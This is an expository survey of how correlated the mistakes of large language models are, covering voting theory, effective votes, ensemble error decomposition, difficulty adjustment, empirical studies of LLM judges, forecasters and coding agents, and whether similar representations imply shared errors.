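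Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem with weaker premises. Votes must still be independent given the circumstances, but voters may sometimes be more likely to be wrong than right. Their probability of being right must exceed one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls below one half by that margin. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones but remain fallible. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches one when the circumstances favour the truth, and one half when they favour neither side.

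If even this weaker premise fails, a larger panel can do worse. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions and a 40% chance on the other fifth, which makes it 80% accurate overall. Suppose also that the models err independently on any given question. A majority vote is then right 84.8% of the time with three models and 85.7% with five. Accuracy falls from seven models onwards and approaches 80% for very large panels, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the fifth of the questions where each model is usually wrong.

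### The effective number of votes

The *effective number of votes* expresses correlation as a loss of panel size. It comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one household may provide less information than ten people from different households. If k models have error records with the same variance v and the same pairwise correlation φ, the variance of their average is

v [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

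For n independent models it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would average out random error equally well:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.5, three models count as 1.5 votes and nine as 1.8. Adding more models cannot raise the total above 1/φ, which is 2 here. With φ = 0.2, the limit is 5, and nine models already count as about 3.5 votes.

Researchers usually use the average φ of all pairs, which summarises a panel well only if the correlations are roughly equal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* checks this by dividing k by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, which measures how strongly the records vary together. If the correlations are all equal, that eigenvalue is exactly 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the two methods agree. For the paper's panel, the two methods gave 2.16 and 2.18.

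The methods can disagree widely when a panel contains close relatives. For example, a panel might have nine equally accurate models, of which five are identical copies and four err independently of all the others. The average φ is 0.28, which gives 2.8 effective votes, while the eigenvalue method gives 1.8. Under majority voting, the panel is exactly as accurate as one model, because the five copies always form the majority. Counting the copies as a single voter would give the ensemble five independent votes.

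The effective number of votes also does not measure accuracy. All three panels with φ = 0.5 in the voting table have 1.5 effective votes, but the accuracy of their majority votes ranges from 72% to 88%.

### Splitting an ensemble's error into parts

For numerical predictions that the ensemble averages, there is an exact relation between disagreement and error. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, start from a result that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. If models make predictions fᵢ, their mean is f̄ and the true value is y, then

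(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the average squared distance of their predictions from the ensemble's. Suppose the true value is 10 and three models predict 9, 12 and 15. Their squared errors are 1, 4 and 25, which average 10. The ensemble predicts their mean, 12, and their average squared distance from it is 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 10 − 6 = 4. It can never exceed the members' average squared error, but here it is larger than the best member's, which is 1.

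More disagreement reduces the ensemble's error only if the members' average error grows by less than the spread does. If the predictions become 6, 12 and 18, the spread rises from 6 to 24, but the average error rises by the same amount, from 10 to 28, so the ensemble's error is still 4. If they become 9, 12 and 24, the spread rises to 42, but the average error rises to 67, so the ensemble's error rises to 25.

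Ueda and Nakano extended the result in 1996 to expected error over repeated training. Apart from noise in the data, the expected squared error of k averaged models is

(average bias)² + (average variance) / k + (1 − 1/k) × (average covariance)

*Bias* is the error that remains in a model's average prediction over many training runs, and *variance* is how much its predictions change from run to run. Adding models to an ensemble shrinks the variance term of its error but leaves the covariance between models. If k models all have variance v and every pair has correlation φ, the variance and covariance terms add up to v[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k. The effective number of votes is based on this expression.

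Wood and colleagues rewrite the expected loss in a form that also holds for other ways of scoring predictions:

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

*Diversity* is the expected disagreement between the members and the ensemble, and it does not depend on the right answer. The breakdown of ensemble error into bias, variance and diversity is exact for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual score for predicted probabilities, but only if the way of combining models fits the score. For squared error, the ensemble must take the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy, it must take the geometric mean of the models' probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1. Wood and colleagues argue against maximising diversity because a change that makes models differ usually affects their bias and variance too, so all three have to be balanced.

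No such formula exists for majority voting, where an answer is either right or wrong. When one of three models dissents, the vote removes an error if the other two are right and discards the right answer if they are wrong, but the amount of disagreement is the same in both cases. The most and least favourable panels in the voting table also differ in this way, although each pair of models in both panels disagrees on 16% of the questions.

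Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, show how the split works with actual models. They asked 15 open-weight models for quantities that can only be estimated, and sampled each model's answers many times. Errors are in powers of ten, so an answer that is a hundred times too large has an error of 2. Each error is the sum of three parts:

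error = μ + cⱼ + u

Here μ is the model's overall bias, cⱼ is its additional average error on question j, and u is the random deviation of one answer. If C and U are the variances of cⱼ and u, averaging N answers gives an expected squared error of μ² + C + U/N, in which only the last term shrinks as N grows. For the typical model, C was about 90% of the variance, and averaging thirty answers reduced the error by less than 2%.

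The same split explains why a lower correlation can bring no benefit. The correlation between two answers is C/(C + U), so making a model more erratic raises U and lowers the correlation, but leaves the shared error C in place. Fortuna and Bertalanič count a change as reducing the shared error only if C falls and the combined answer improves.

### Questions that are hard for everyone

Models can fail on the same question because it is hard or because they share a flaw. A hard question may be ambiguous, lack necessary information or require a long calculation. A shared flaw might be a misconception that several models learned from the same web pages. The car-wash question requires no special knowledge, so the models' failure on it looks more like the result of a shared flaw.

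Engineers met this problem in software long before language models. For critical systems such as flight control, separate teams can write programs to the same specification and let the programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked when such programs would fail independently. They let θ(x) be the share of all programs the teams might have written that fail on input x. If two programs are drawn at random from this population, the probability that both fail on the same random input is

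average of θ(x)² = μ² + Var(θ)

where μ is now the average failure rate. Independence would give only μ². The programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, even when the teams never communicate. In the terms used for models, φ = Var(θ) / [μ(1 − μ)].

If two models each fail on 5% of the questions in one half of a test and 35% in the other, their average error rate is 20%. Even if they err independently on each question, both fail on 6.25% of the questions, not the 4% that the average rate implies, and φ is 0.14. The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. For a hypothetical distribution they considered realistic, Eckhardt and Lee found that reducing the system's failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, while the independence formula predicted five.

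The cause of the correlation makes no difference to the vote, but it matters when choosing another model. A model without the others' misconception can correct them, whereas no model can supply information that the question lacks. Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) cannot distinguish these cases because it measures how often a particular population fails on input x. If every programmer had learned from the same faulty textbook, the inputs that the book gets wrong would count as difficult.

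### Conditioning on difficulty

Researchers usually try to separate the causes by comparing models only on questions of similar difficulty. In the example with error rates of 5% and 35%, φ is 0 within each half, so difficulty explains all of the correlation. Any correlation that remained within the halves would suggest shared flaws.

Separating the models' shared flaws from the effect of hard questions requires a measure of difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures difficulty by disagreement among 100 human annotators, then simulates judges that err independently within each of three difficulty groups. By this estimate, difficulty explains only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting on the paper's main dataset. But models may not find the same questions hard as people do, and questions within a group still vary in difficulty. With ten groups, the share rose to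 13.5%. The remainder is therefore an uncertain estimate of the models' shared flaws and may be too high.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. They use item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where the probability that model j is right on item i is

P(right) = σ(aᵢsⱼ + dᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how strongly success depends on ability, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The method subtracts these probabilities from the actual results and correlates what is left. On two large collections of multiple-choice results, allowing difficulty to vary between items greatly reduced the correlations, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

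That result could mean that the models share few flaws, or that the method counted shared flaws as difficulty. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method can rate a wrong option as difficult because most models choose it. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain any pattern of agreement. For example, if three models always succeed or fail together, labeling each question "easy" or "impossible" leaves no correlation to explain.

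To test how much the choice of models matters, the researchers first fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone. The estimated correlations between these models nearly disappeared because the method had learned what was difficult for OpenAI's models. The estimates rose when the researchers added models from other developers. The same happened with simple income-prediction models whose designs they controlled. Shared flaws are therefore hardest to detect when every available model has them.

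Using the same answers to measure both difficulty and correlation can make independent models look negatively correlated. For example, among questions that exactly one of three models got wrong, no two models ever fail together, whatever the cause of their mistakes. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of multilingual models' reasoning, has a related problem because it adjusts for difficulty by counting correct answers to each question. A shared wrong answer lowers that count, so the adjustment removes part of the effect under study, and the paper treats its adjusted result as a lower bound.

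Estimating difficulty from models outside the pair avoids this arithmetic problem, but a misconception common to all the models still looks like difficulty. Errors in the answer key also look like difficulty, because models that give the right answer then appear to fail together. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible labelling errors. Removing those questions changed the models' average errors only slightly, but they could not tell whether the remaining shared error came from similar training text or from the questions themselves.

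Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the assumptions about difficulty on theoretical grounds, repeating the analysis under several reasonable alternatives and investigating any differences. In their collection of 451 mostly open-weight models, a more flexible analysis found two clusters, which matched the models' developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects. This suggests shared flaws. Their other collection, of 72 models including the GPT and Claude families, had too little variety to show whether the models shared flaws or the same questions were just hard for all of them.

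## How correlated the mistakes of large language models are

Large language models fail on the same problems more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Researchers have found this in multiple-choice tests, judging tasks, calculations and computer programs. The size of the effect is less certain, because a faulty answer key or an ambiguous question can make mistakes look correlated even when the models' real mistakes are independent.

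### Hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions

Kim and colleagues made the largest comparison, using published answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard provided answers from 349 open models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Many of these models are adaptations of another developer's base model. Stanford's Helm leaderboard provided answers from 71 models, including proprietary ones, to 14,042 questions with four options.

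When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option on average 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on Helm. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%, respectively. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict.

A regression then estimated how much shared traits raise agreement between two models. Sharing a developer raised it by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, a label that also distinguishes between families of transformers, raised it by 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Helm lacks this information for many of its models. Models of similar size also agreed more. But two models of average accuracy with different developers and base architectures still agreed about 40% of the time on Hugging Face, three times the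 rate expected by chance, so switching developers removes only a small part of the agreement.

Accuracy mattered too. The regression coefficients imply these rates for two models from different developers (and, on Hugging Face, with different base architectures):

| Accuracy of the two models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both one standard deviation above average | 45% | 74% |
| One above, one below | 38% | 58% |
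| Both one standard deviation below average | 39% | 52% |
| Random choice among wrong options | 13% | 33% |

On Helm, agreement between models rises steadily with their accuracy. On Hugging Face, two weak models agree about as often as a weak and a strong one, and only pairs of strong models agree noticeably more. The published margins of error are very small, but each Hugging Face model appears in 348 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

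### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard using CAPA, a chance-adjusted measure of similarity that also counts which wrong answers the models give. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group.

CAPA rose with accuracy both on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions from 14 subjects, and on 23 multiple-choice tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. The trend also held within individual subjects and tasks. To check whether hard questions explained the trend, the researchers grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was about the same at every difficulty level, though slightly higher for the hardest questions.

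The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Falcon3-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a CAPA of 0.04 as base models and 0.17 after instruction tuning. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. Another possible reason is that CAPA depends on confidence, so the score can rise when two models become more confident in the answers they share, even if no answers change. The researchers found consistent trends with other measures, so confidence is unlikely to fully explain the steeper trend.

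The two studies don't independently confirm each other. Both took results from the same leaderboard. Kim and colleagues used 12,032 questions there, evidently those of MMLU-Pro, and Goel and colleagues kept 11,828 of the MMLU-Pro questions. Any flaw in the shared questions would affect both studies.

### Grading and hiring

When a language model is used to judge another model's answers, it will mark a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the key for grading all the others. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

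Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

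Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since a human rating that is too high or too low shifts every model's error in the same direction.

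The researchers then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so shared errors may not account for the full 20%.

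### A panel of nine judges

Averages over hundreds of models include many models that nobody would put on a panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, by Guneet Kohli of Apple, examines nine well-known models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items of this kind from each of two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and 1,000 from AlphaNLI, where the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. For each of these items, 100 people had each given an answer, and the most common one counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two responses to a request.

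| Test | Mean φ | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority vote fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction for independent judges, and it beat the best single judge on only one test, by 0.2 points. This comparison slightly favors the best judge, which can be identified only once the correct answers are known. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

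On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 items, and their answer was wrong on 29 of those. Asking them to reason step by step raised the mean φ to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

Whether two models came from the same company also made little difference here. The correlation was 0.44 between the two OpenAI models and between the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.39 between models from different families. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a φ of 0.60.

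### Wrong answer keys

The false agreement that a wrong answer key creates is small for weak models, which make many real mistakes, and large for accurate ones. Suppose 3% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong, and two equally accurate models make their real mistakes independently, choosing among the wrong options at random:

| True accuracy of both models | Apparent φ | Apparent rate of choosing the same wrong option |
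|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 36% |
| 80% | 0.09 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.35 | 89% |

With a perfect answer key, φ would be 0 and the rate 33% in every row. A few wrong answers in the key can therefore create the trend that Kim and Goel and their colleagues report, in which better models seem to make more similar mistakes.

Errors in the answer keys probably explain little of the agreement between models on MMLU-Pro, where models such as Llama-3.1-70B were right only about half the time. These errors could matter more on Helm, where accuracies are higher.

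Errors in the reference labels could matter most for the three frontier models that Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested. Each model disagreed with the labels on about 8% of 400 response pairs, and the average correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.56. If 5% of the labels were wrong, or 20 pairs, three such models with otherwise independent errors would also have a φ of 0.56. There is no evidence that the labels are that bad, and a shared bias among the models would give the same result. Telling these explanations apart would require rereading the pairs on which all three models disagreed with the label.

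### Tempting options and contested labels

Tempting wrong options could account for the average agreement on both leaderboards. If one wrong option attracted 75% of the mistakes on every Helm question, and the other two split the rest equally, independent models would choose the same answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, the rate Kim and colleagues observed. On a ten-option test, the most tempting wrong option would need to attract 64% of the mistakes to produce the 42% agreement observed on Hugging Face. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, and that more accurate models may prefer them.

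This objection is weaker than the one about wrong answer keys, because the models really are wrong. It mainly affects the explanation of why they make the same mistakes. If people who fail a question choose the same wrong option as the models, the question is misleading; if they don't, the models probably share a misconception. Neither leaderboard comparison includes wrong answers from people, so neither can be used to tell which explanation is right.

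A different objection to Kohli's tests is that people disagree about the answers. At least 80% of the 100 annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. When 45 people choose "implies" and 40 choose "leaves open", nine models that choose "leaves open" all count as wrong, though almost as many people chose that answer as chose "implies".

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives a rough estimate of how much disputed labels contribute to the correlation between models' errors. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from each item's 100 human answers. The simulated people are independent on each item, so their errors correlate only because some items divide people more than others. The panels provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.08 on MNLI, 0.12 on SNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI. The models' correlations were two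 to five times as high, so disputed labels do not account for most of them.

Two other results support this. On the 179 items with clear human agreement, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. The judges also shared a bias towards "contradicts". It was the correct label for 16.5% of the MNLI items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the confusions on items that all nine judges failed.

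The simulated human panels draw each label separately, which removes any tendency of the same annotators to err together. The finding that human panels provide about twice as many effective votes may therefore overstate how independent real people are.

### Undisclosed relatives

Some models that seem separate may share an origin that their developers have not disclosed. The clearest candidates are Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Kim and colleagues found that the two made nearly identical mistakes. Both were wrong on about 22% of Helm questions.

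One such pair hardly affects an average over the 2,485 pairs on Helm, but it could decide almost every vote on a panel of three models. Distillation is harder to rule out as a general cause of agreement. If many developers trained their models on answers from the same few systems, agreement would rise across the whole leaderboard, and comparing developers' names would not reveal the shared source.

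### Forecasts and calculations

Multiple-choice tests allow only a few possible mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

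Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single forecaster, but the figure cannot support this. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, which creates a correlation even between unrelated forecasts. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick probabilities that have nothing to do with each other or with the events. If each one's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the errors will have a correlation of

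0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25²) = 0.80

where the first 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. The observed 0.77 is no higher than this. Spiro also notes that errors among human forecasters typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, citing earlier research, but that comparison is valid only if the earlier work defined errors in the same way and used similar questions. Comparing the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove most of the problem.

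The models' average bias is better evidence of a shared flaw. All three overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

Calculation problems are useful here because each has a definite answer and a practically unlimited number of wrong ones. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) gave 500 everyday calculation problems to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models got 45–63% of the problems right, and the correlations between them ranged from about 0.40 to 0.65. These correlations are at least as high as those between Kohli's judges, but when models failed on the same problem, they often made different errors.

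One problem was to calculate the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5% annual interest, compounded weekly. Gemini and Grok gave the correct answer, $53,892.27. The other three systems each gave a different wrong answer ($53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45), so the correct answer was the most common even though most of the systems were wrong.

The scoring may also have inflated the correlations. The research team included staff of Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the correct answers. A response counted as correct only if it exactly matched the calculator's displayed figure after rounding, and about 35% of the errors mainly concerned rounding. If a calculator uses a slightly unusual constant, every model that uses the standard one will be marked wrong on the same problem.

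### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known experiment on independent failure is much older than language models. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to the same specification without communicating. Each program used a set of radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

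In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code on their own. They combined five such systems with 23 models and asked each combination for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 preliminary tests and were then run on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from those of a reference program.

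Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average failure rate from 387 to 131 per million. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

That average of 131 combines groups of three that never failed on this test with 5,452 groups that must have failed about 416 times each, on nearly all of the 429 inputs where programs failed together. This would happen if about 18 of the 48 programs had the same fault, because a group would then fail whenever it included at least two of them. Ron and colleagues did find that the failures came from a small number of recurring bugs, which appeared across different agents and programming languages. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed less than once in a million inputs on average.

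Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous sentence has much the same effect as a disputed label, since programs based on a different reading from the reference program's all fail on the same inputs. Even if that reading is reasonable, someone who relies on the vote still gets a wrong launch decision, and adding more programs would not correct it if most of them were based on the same reading.

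The 48 programs also came from fewer than 48 separately trained models, because a single model could contribute three, one in each language. Some of the excess failures may therefore come from a model repeating its own mistake in another language. Several models came from the same developer, which further reduces the variety.

### Open-ended writing

A request for a metaphor has no wrong answer, so models can't make correlated errors on it. The similarity of their answers still matters to anyone who consults several models for a wider range of ideas.

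Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, with detailed results for 25. Each model answered every request 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into vectors with an embedding model and measured how similar the vectors were. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some models also used the same phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases. In the best-known example, most metaphors about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

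Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, because any two descriptions of an iPhone case will have much in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The median similarity was 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the re-analysis's main threshold for convergence. The low end of the similarity range between different models is therefore no higher than the median for answers with different ideas.

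Some of the effect remained under the stricter comparison. Answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the answers with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the published evidence does not establish the effect, partly because nobody collected people's answers to the same requests, but they do not claim to have disproved it.

They also re-examined the metaphors about time, using 750 answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Several methods found more than two groups of answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the famous example is not typical. Jiang and colleagues have apparently revised their text since. They now describe two "visually prominent regions" in a plot and say the unrelated answers are only a reference for the scale.

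The disagreement is more about how to describe the answers than about whether they repeat one idea. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' metaphors and in 90.2% of those from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues supplied. Someone who asks two of these models for a metaphor about time will probably get a river from both. But Schaeffer and colleagues found many less common images too, often because a model offered several metaphors at once. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Part of the sameness therefore depends on how people ask, and they can get a different idea without adding another model.

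### Models released in 2026

Most of these measurements were made on models that are no longer current. The two leaderboard comparisons appeared in 2025 and used models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Kohli's nine judges date from 2024 and 2025, Spiro's forecasters include GPT-4o, and Herambourg and colleagues tested the systems available in October 2025.

The coding experiment is more recent and includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its totals combine their results with those of older and smaller models. The main evidence on newer frontier models is the test by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in which the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more strongly correlated than those of five smaller open-weight judges. The direction of this difference is consistent with the 2025 studies, but it comes from a single small test in which a few wrong labels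 would have a large effect on the results for the most accurate models.

No one seems to have compared hundreds of 2026 models on the scale of the study by Kim and colleagues. Such a comparison would take fairly little work if leaderboards published each model's answer to every question, as the two older leaderboards did. It would also need harder questions with carefully checked answer keys, because faulty questions affect the results more when models make fewer real mistakes.

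## Whether similar representations imply shared mistakes

Large language models represent the same text in similar ways, and they often fail on the same questions. If the similarity causes the shared failures, a high similarity score should predict that two models will fail together. But shared training text could also explain both, in which case the score might be a poor predictor of shared mistakes.

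### Two small cases

Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions, and each model represents a question as two numbers. Models A and B have identical representations, but A answers yes when the first number is positive and B answers yes when the second is. Model C has a different representation but uses the same rule as A.

| Question | Right answer | Representation in A and B | A's answer | B's answer | Representation in C | C's answer |
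|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | (1, 1) | yes | yes | (1, 10) | yes |
| 2 | yes | (1, −1) | yes | no | (1, −10) | yes |
| 3 | yes | (−1, 1) | no | yes | (−1, −10) | no |
| 4 | no | (−1, −1) | no | no | (−1, 10) | no |

A and B have a CKA of 1, the highest possible, but they never fail on the same question. The correlation between their errors, φ, is −0.33, so they fail together less often than independent models would. A and C always give the same answer and both fail on question 3, so their φ is 1. Yet their CKA is only 0.007, and each question's nearest neighbour in C is the farthest point from it in A. Choosing the pair with the lower CKA for an ensemble would therefore combine two models that cannot correct each other's mistakes.

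Real output layers are less arbitrary than those of A and B. A language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix to score the possible next tokens, and training fits that matrix to the text. If two models had identical final vectors and training found the best matrix for each on the same text, they would give the same probabilities on that text. A and B differ because neither has a good rule for the representation they share. Answering yes whenever the two numbers add up to more than −1 would get all four questions right.

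That argument holds only if the final vectors are identical, and small differences can matter a lot. Suppose two models' representations vary equally along ten uncorrelated directions, and the models share nine of them. Their CKA is 0.9, but their mistakes can be unrelated if the answer depends on the direction they don't share. If one shared direction holds 99% of the variance and the answer depends on an unshared direction that holds the other 1%, CKA can be above 0.999 and the mistakes can still be unrelated.

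### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that representation and function can come apart in both directions. They analysed networks with two linear layers:

h = W₁x, and ŷ = W₂h

where x is the input, h the representation and ŷ the output. Keeping W₁ and changing W₂ gives the same representation with a different function, as in models A and B. For the other direction, W₁ can stretch or skew the representation while W₂ undoes the change, the same freedom that Shi and colleagues found in linear autoencoders.

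Braun and colleagues showed that there is still more freedom when the inputs vary in ways that do not matter to the task. The first layer can respond to this irrelevant variation in almost any way, as long as the second layer can cancel the response. They derived a formula that describes all pairs of weight matrices that fit the training data as well as possible. To illustrate it, they picked a solution in which the representations of the training items formed the shape of an elephant, while the network's outputs on those items were still correct.

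The freedom largely disappears if the network must also keep certain quantities small. Among all the optimal solutions, take those that minimise

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the training inputs. The training data then fix the representations of those inputs up to rotation and reflection, so any two such networks have the same table of inner products. Minimising ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² also gives a unique table, but generally a different one. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each with a representation that reflects the task, and still not match perfectly.

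A network might end up with such a solution because it has to tolerate noise in its weights. Errors in W₂ affect the output more when the representations are large, and errors in W₁ affect it more when W₂ is large, so both are small in a robust network. Neither tolerance to input noise nor good performance on new data limits the representations in this way.

These distinctions affect how well similarity measures work. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's representations from another's. On average, the predictions were only slightly better when the two networks computed the same function than when they computed different ones, and the type of solution mattered more.

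They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its representations of 1,024 images until these formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image.

The researchers chose the unusual solutions deliberately, so their results don't establish how often similar representations occur without similar functions, or the reverse, in practice. Before they changed the digit network, ordinary training from small starting weights had given it representations that reflected the ten digits. Two language models with similar training may well develop similar representations and give similar answers. But the proof means that one cannot infer similar answers from similar representations without knowing something about how the models were trained.

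### What a new readout could extract

A result from 2026 seems to contradict the proof. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. They define both in terms of information. Let X be the input, Y the right answer, and Z₁ and Z₂ the two models' representations. The models are functionally similar if

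I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

where I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about the right answer for someone who already knows Z₁. They are representationally similar if the same holds with X in place of Y, so that neither representation adds anything about the input.

The right answer depends only on the input, so two representations with the same information about the input must have the same information about the answer. But two representations with the same information about the answer can have different information about the input, because models can discard different details that are irrelevant to the task. For example, one model might retain a question's length and the other its writing style.

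Information can be present in a representation but hard to extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also consider *usable information*, the information that a chosen family of readouts, such as all linear ones, can extract. The result still holds if maps from that family can convert each representation into the other without loss, and if combining two such maps gives another map in the family. Whether two representations count as similar then depends on the family. For example, no linear map recovers A's second number from C's representation, but a readout that can multiply recovers it by multiplying C's two numbers and dividing by ten.

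The sufficiency result and the proof by Braun and colleagues are compatible because they are based on different definitions of function. Almudévar and Ortega define it as what the best newly fitted readout could do with a representation, and they note that the models' existing output layers need not agree. Braun and colleagues define it as what the network computes with its own weights. Models A and B are functionally similar by the first definition, since the same new rule would answer all four questions correctly from either representation, but by the second they differ on half the questions. The second definition is the relevant one for an ensemble, because an ensemble combines the answers that models give with their own layers.

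The first sense still matters for some shared failures. If neither representation contains a fact that the question requires, no later layer can recover it from those vectors, and both models have to guess unless the fact is available elsewhere. In a transformer, it may be available at earlier tokens, where attention in later layers can still fetch it, even if it is missing from the vectors a researcher compares.

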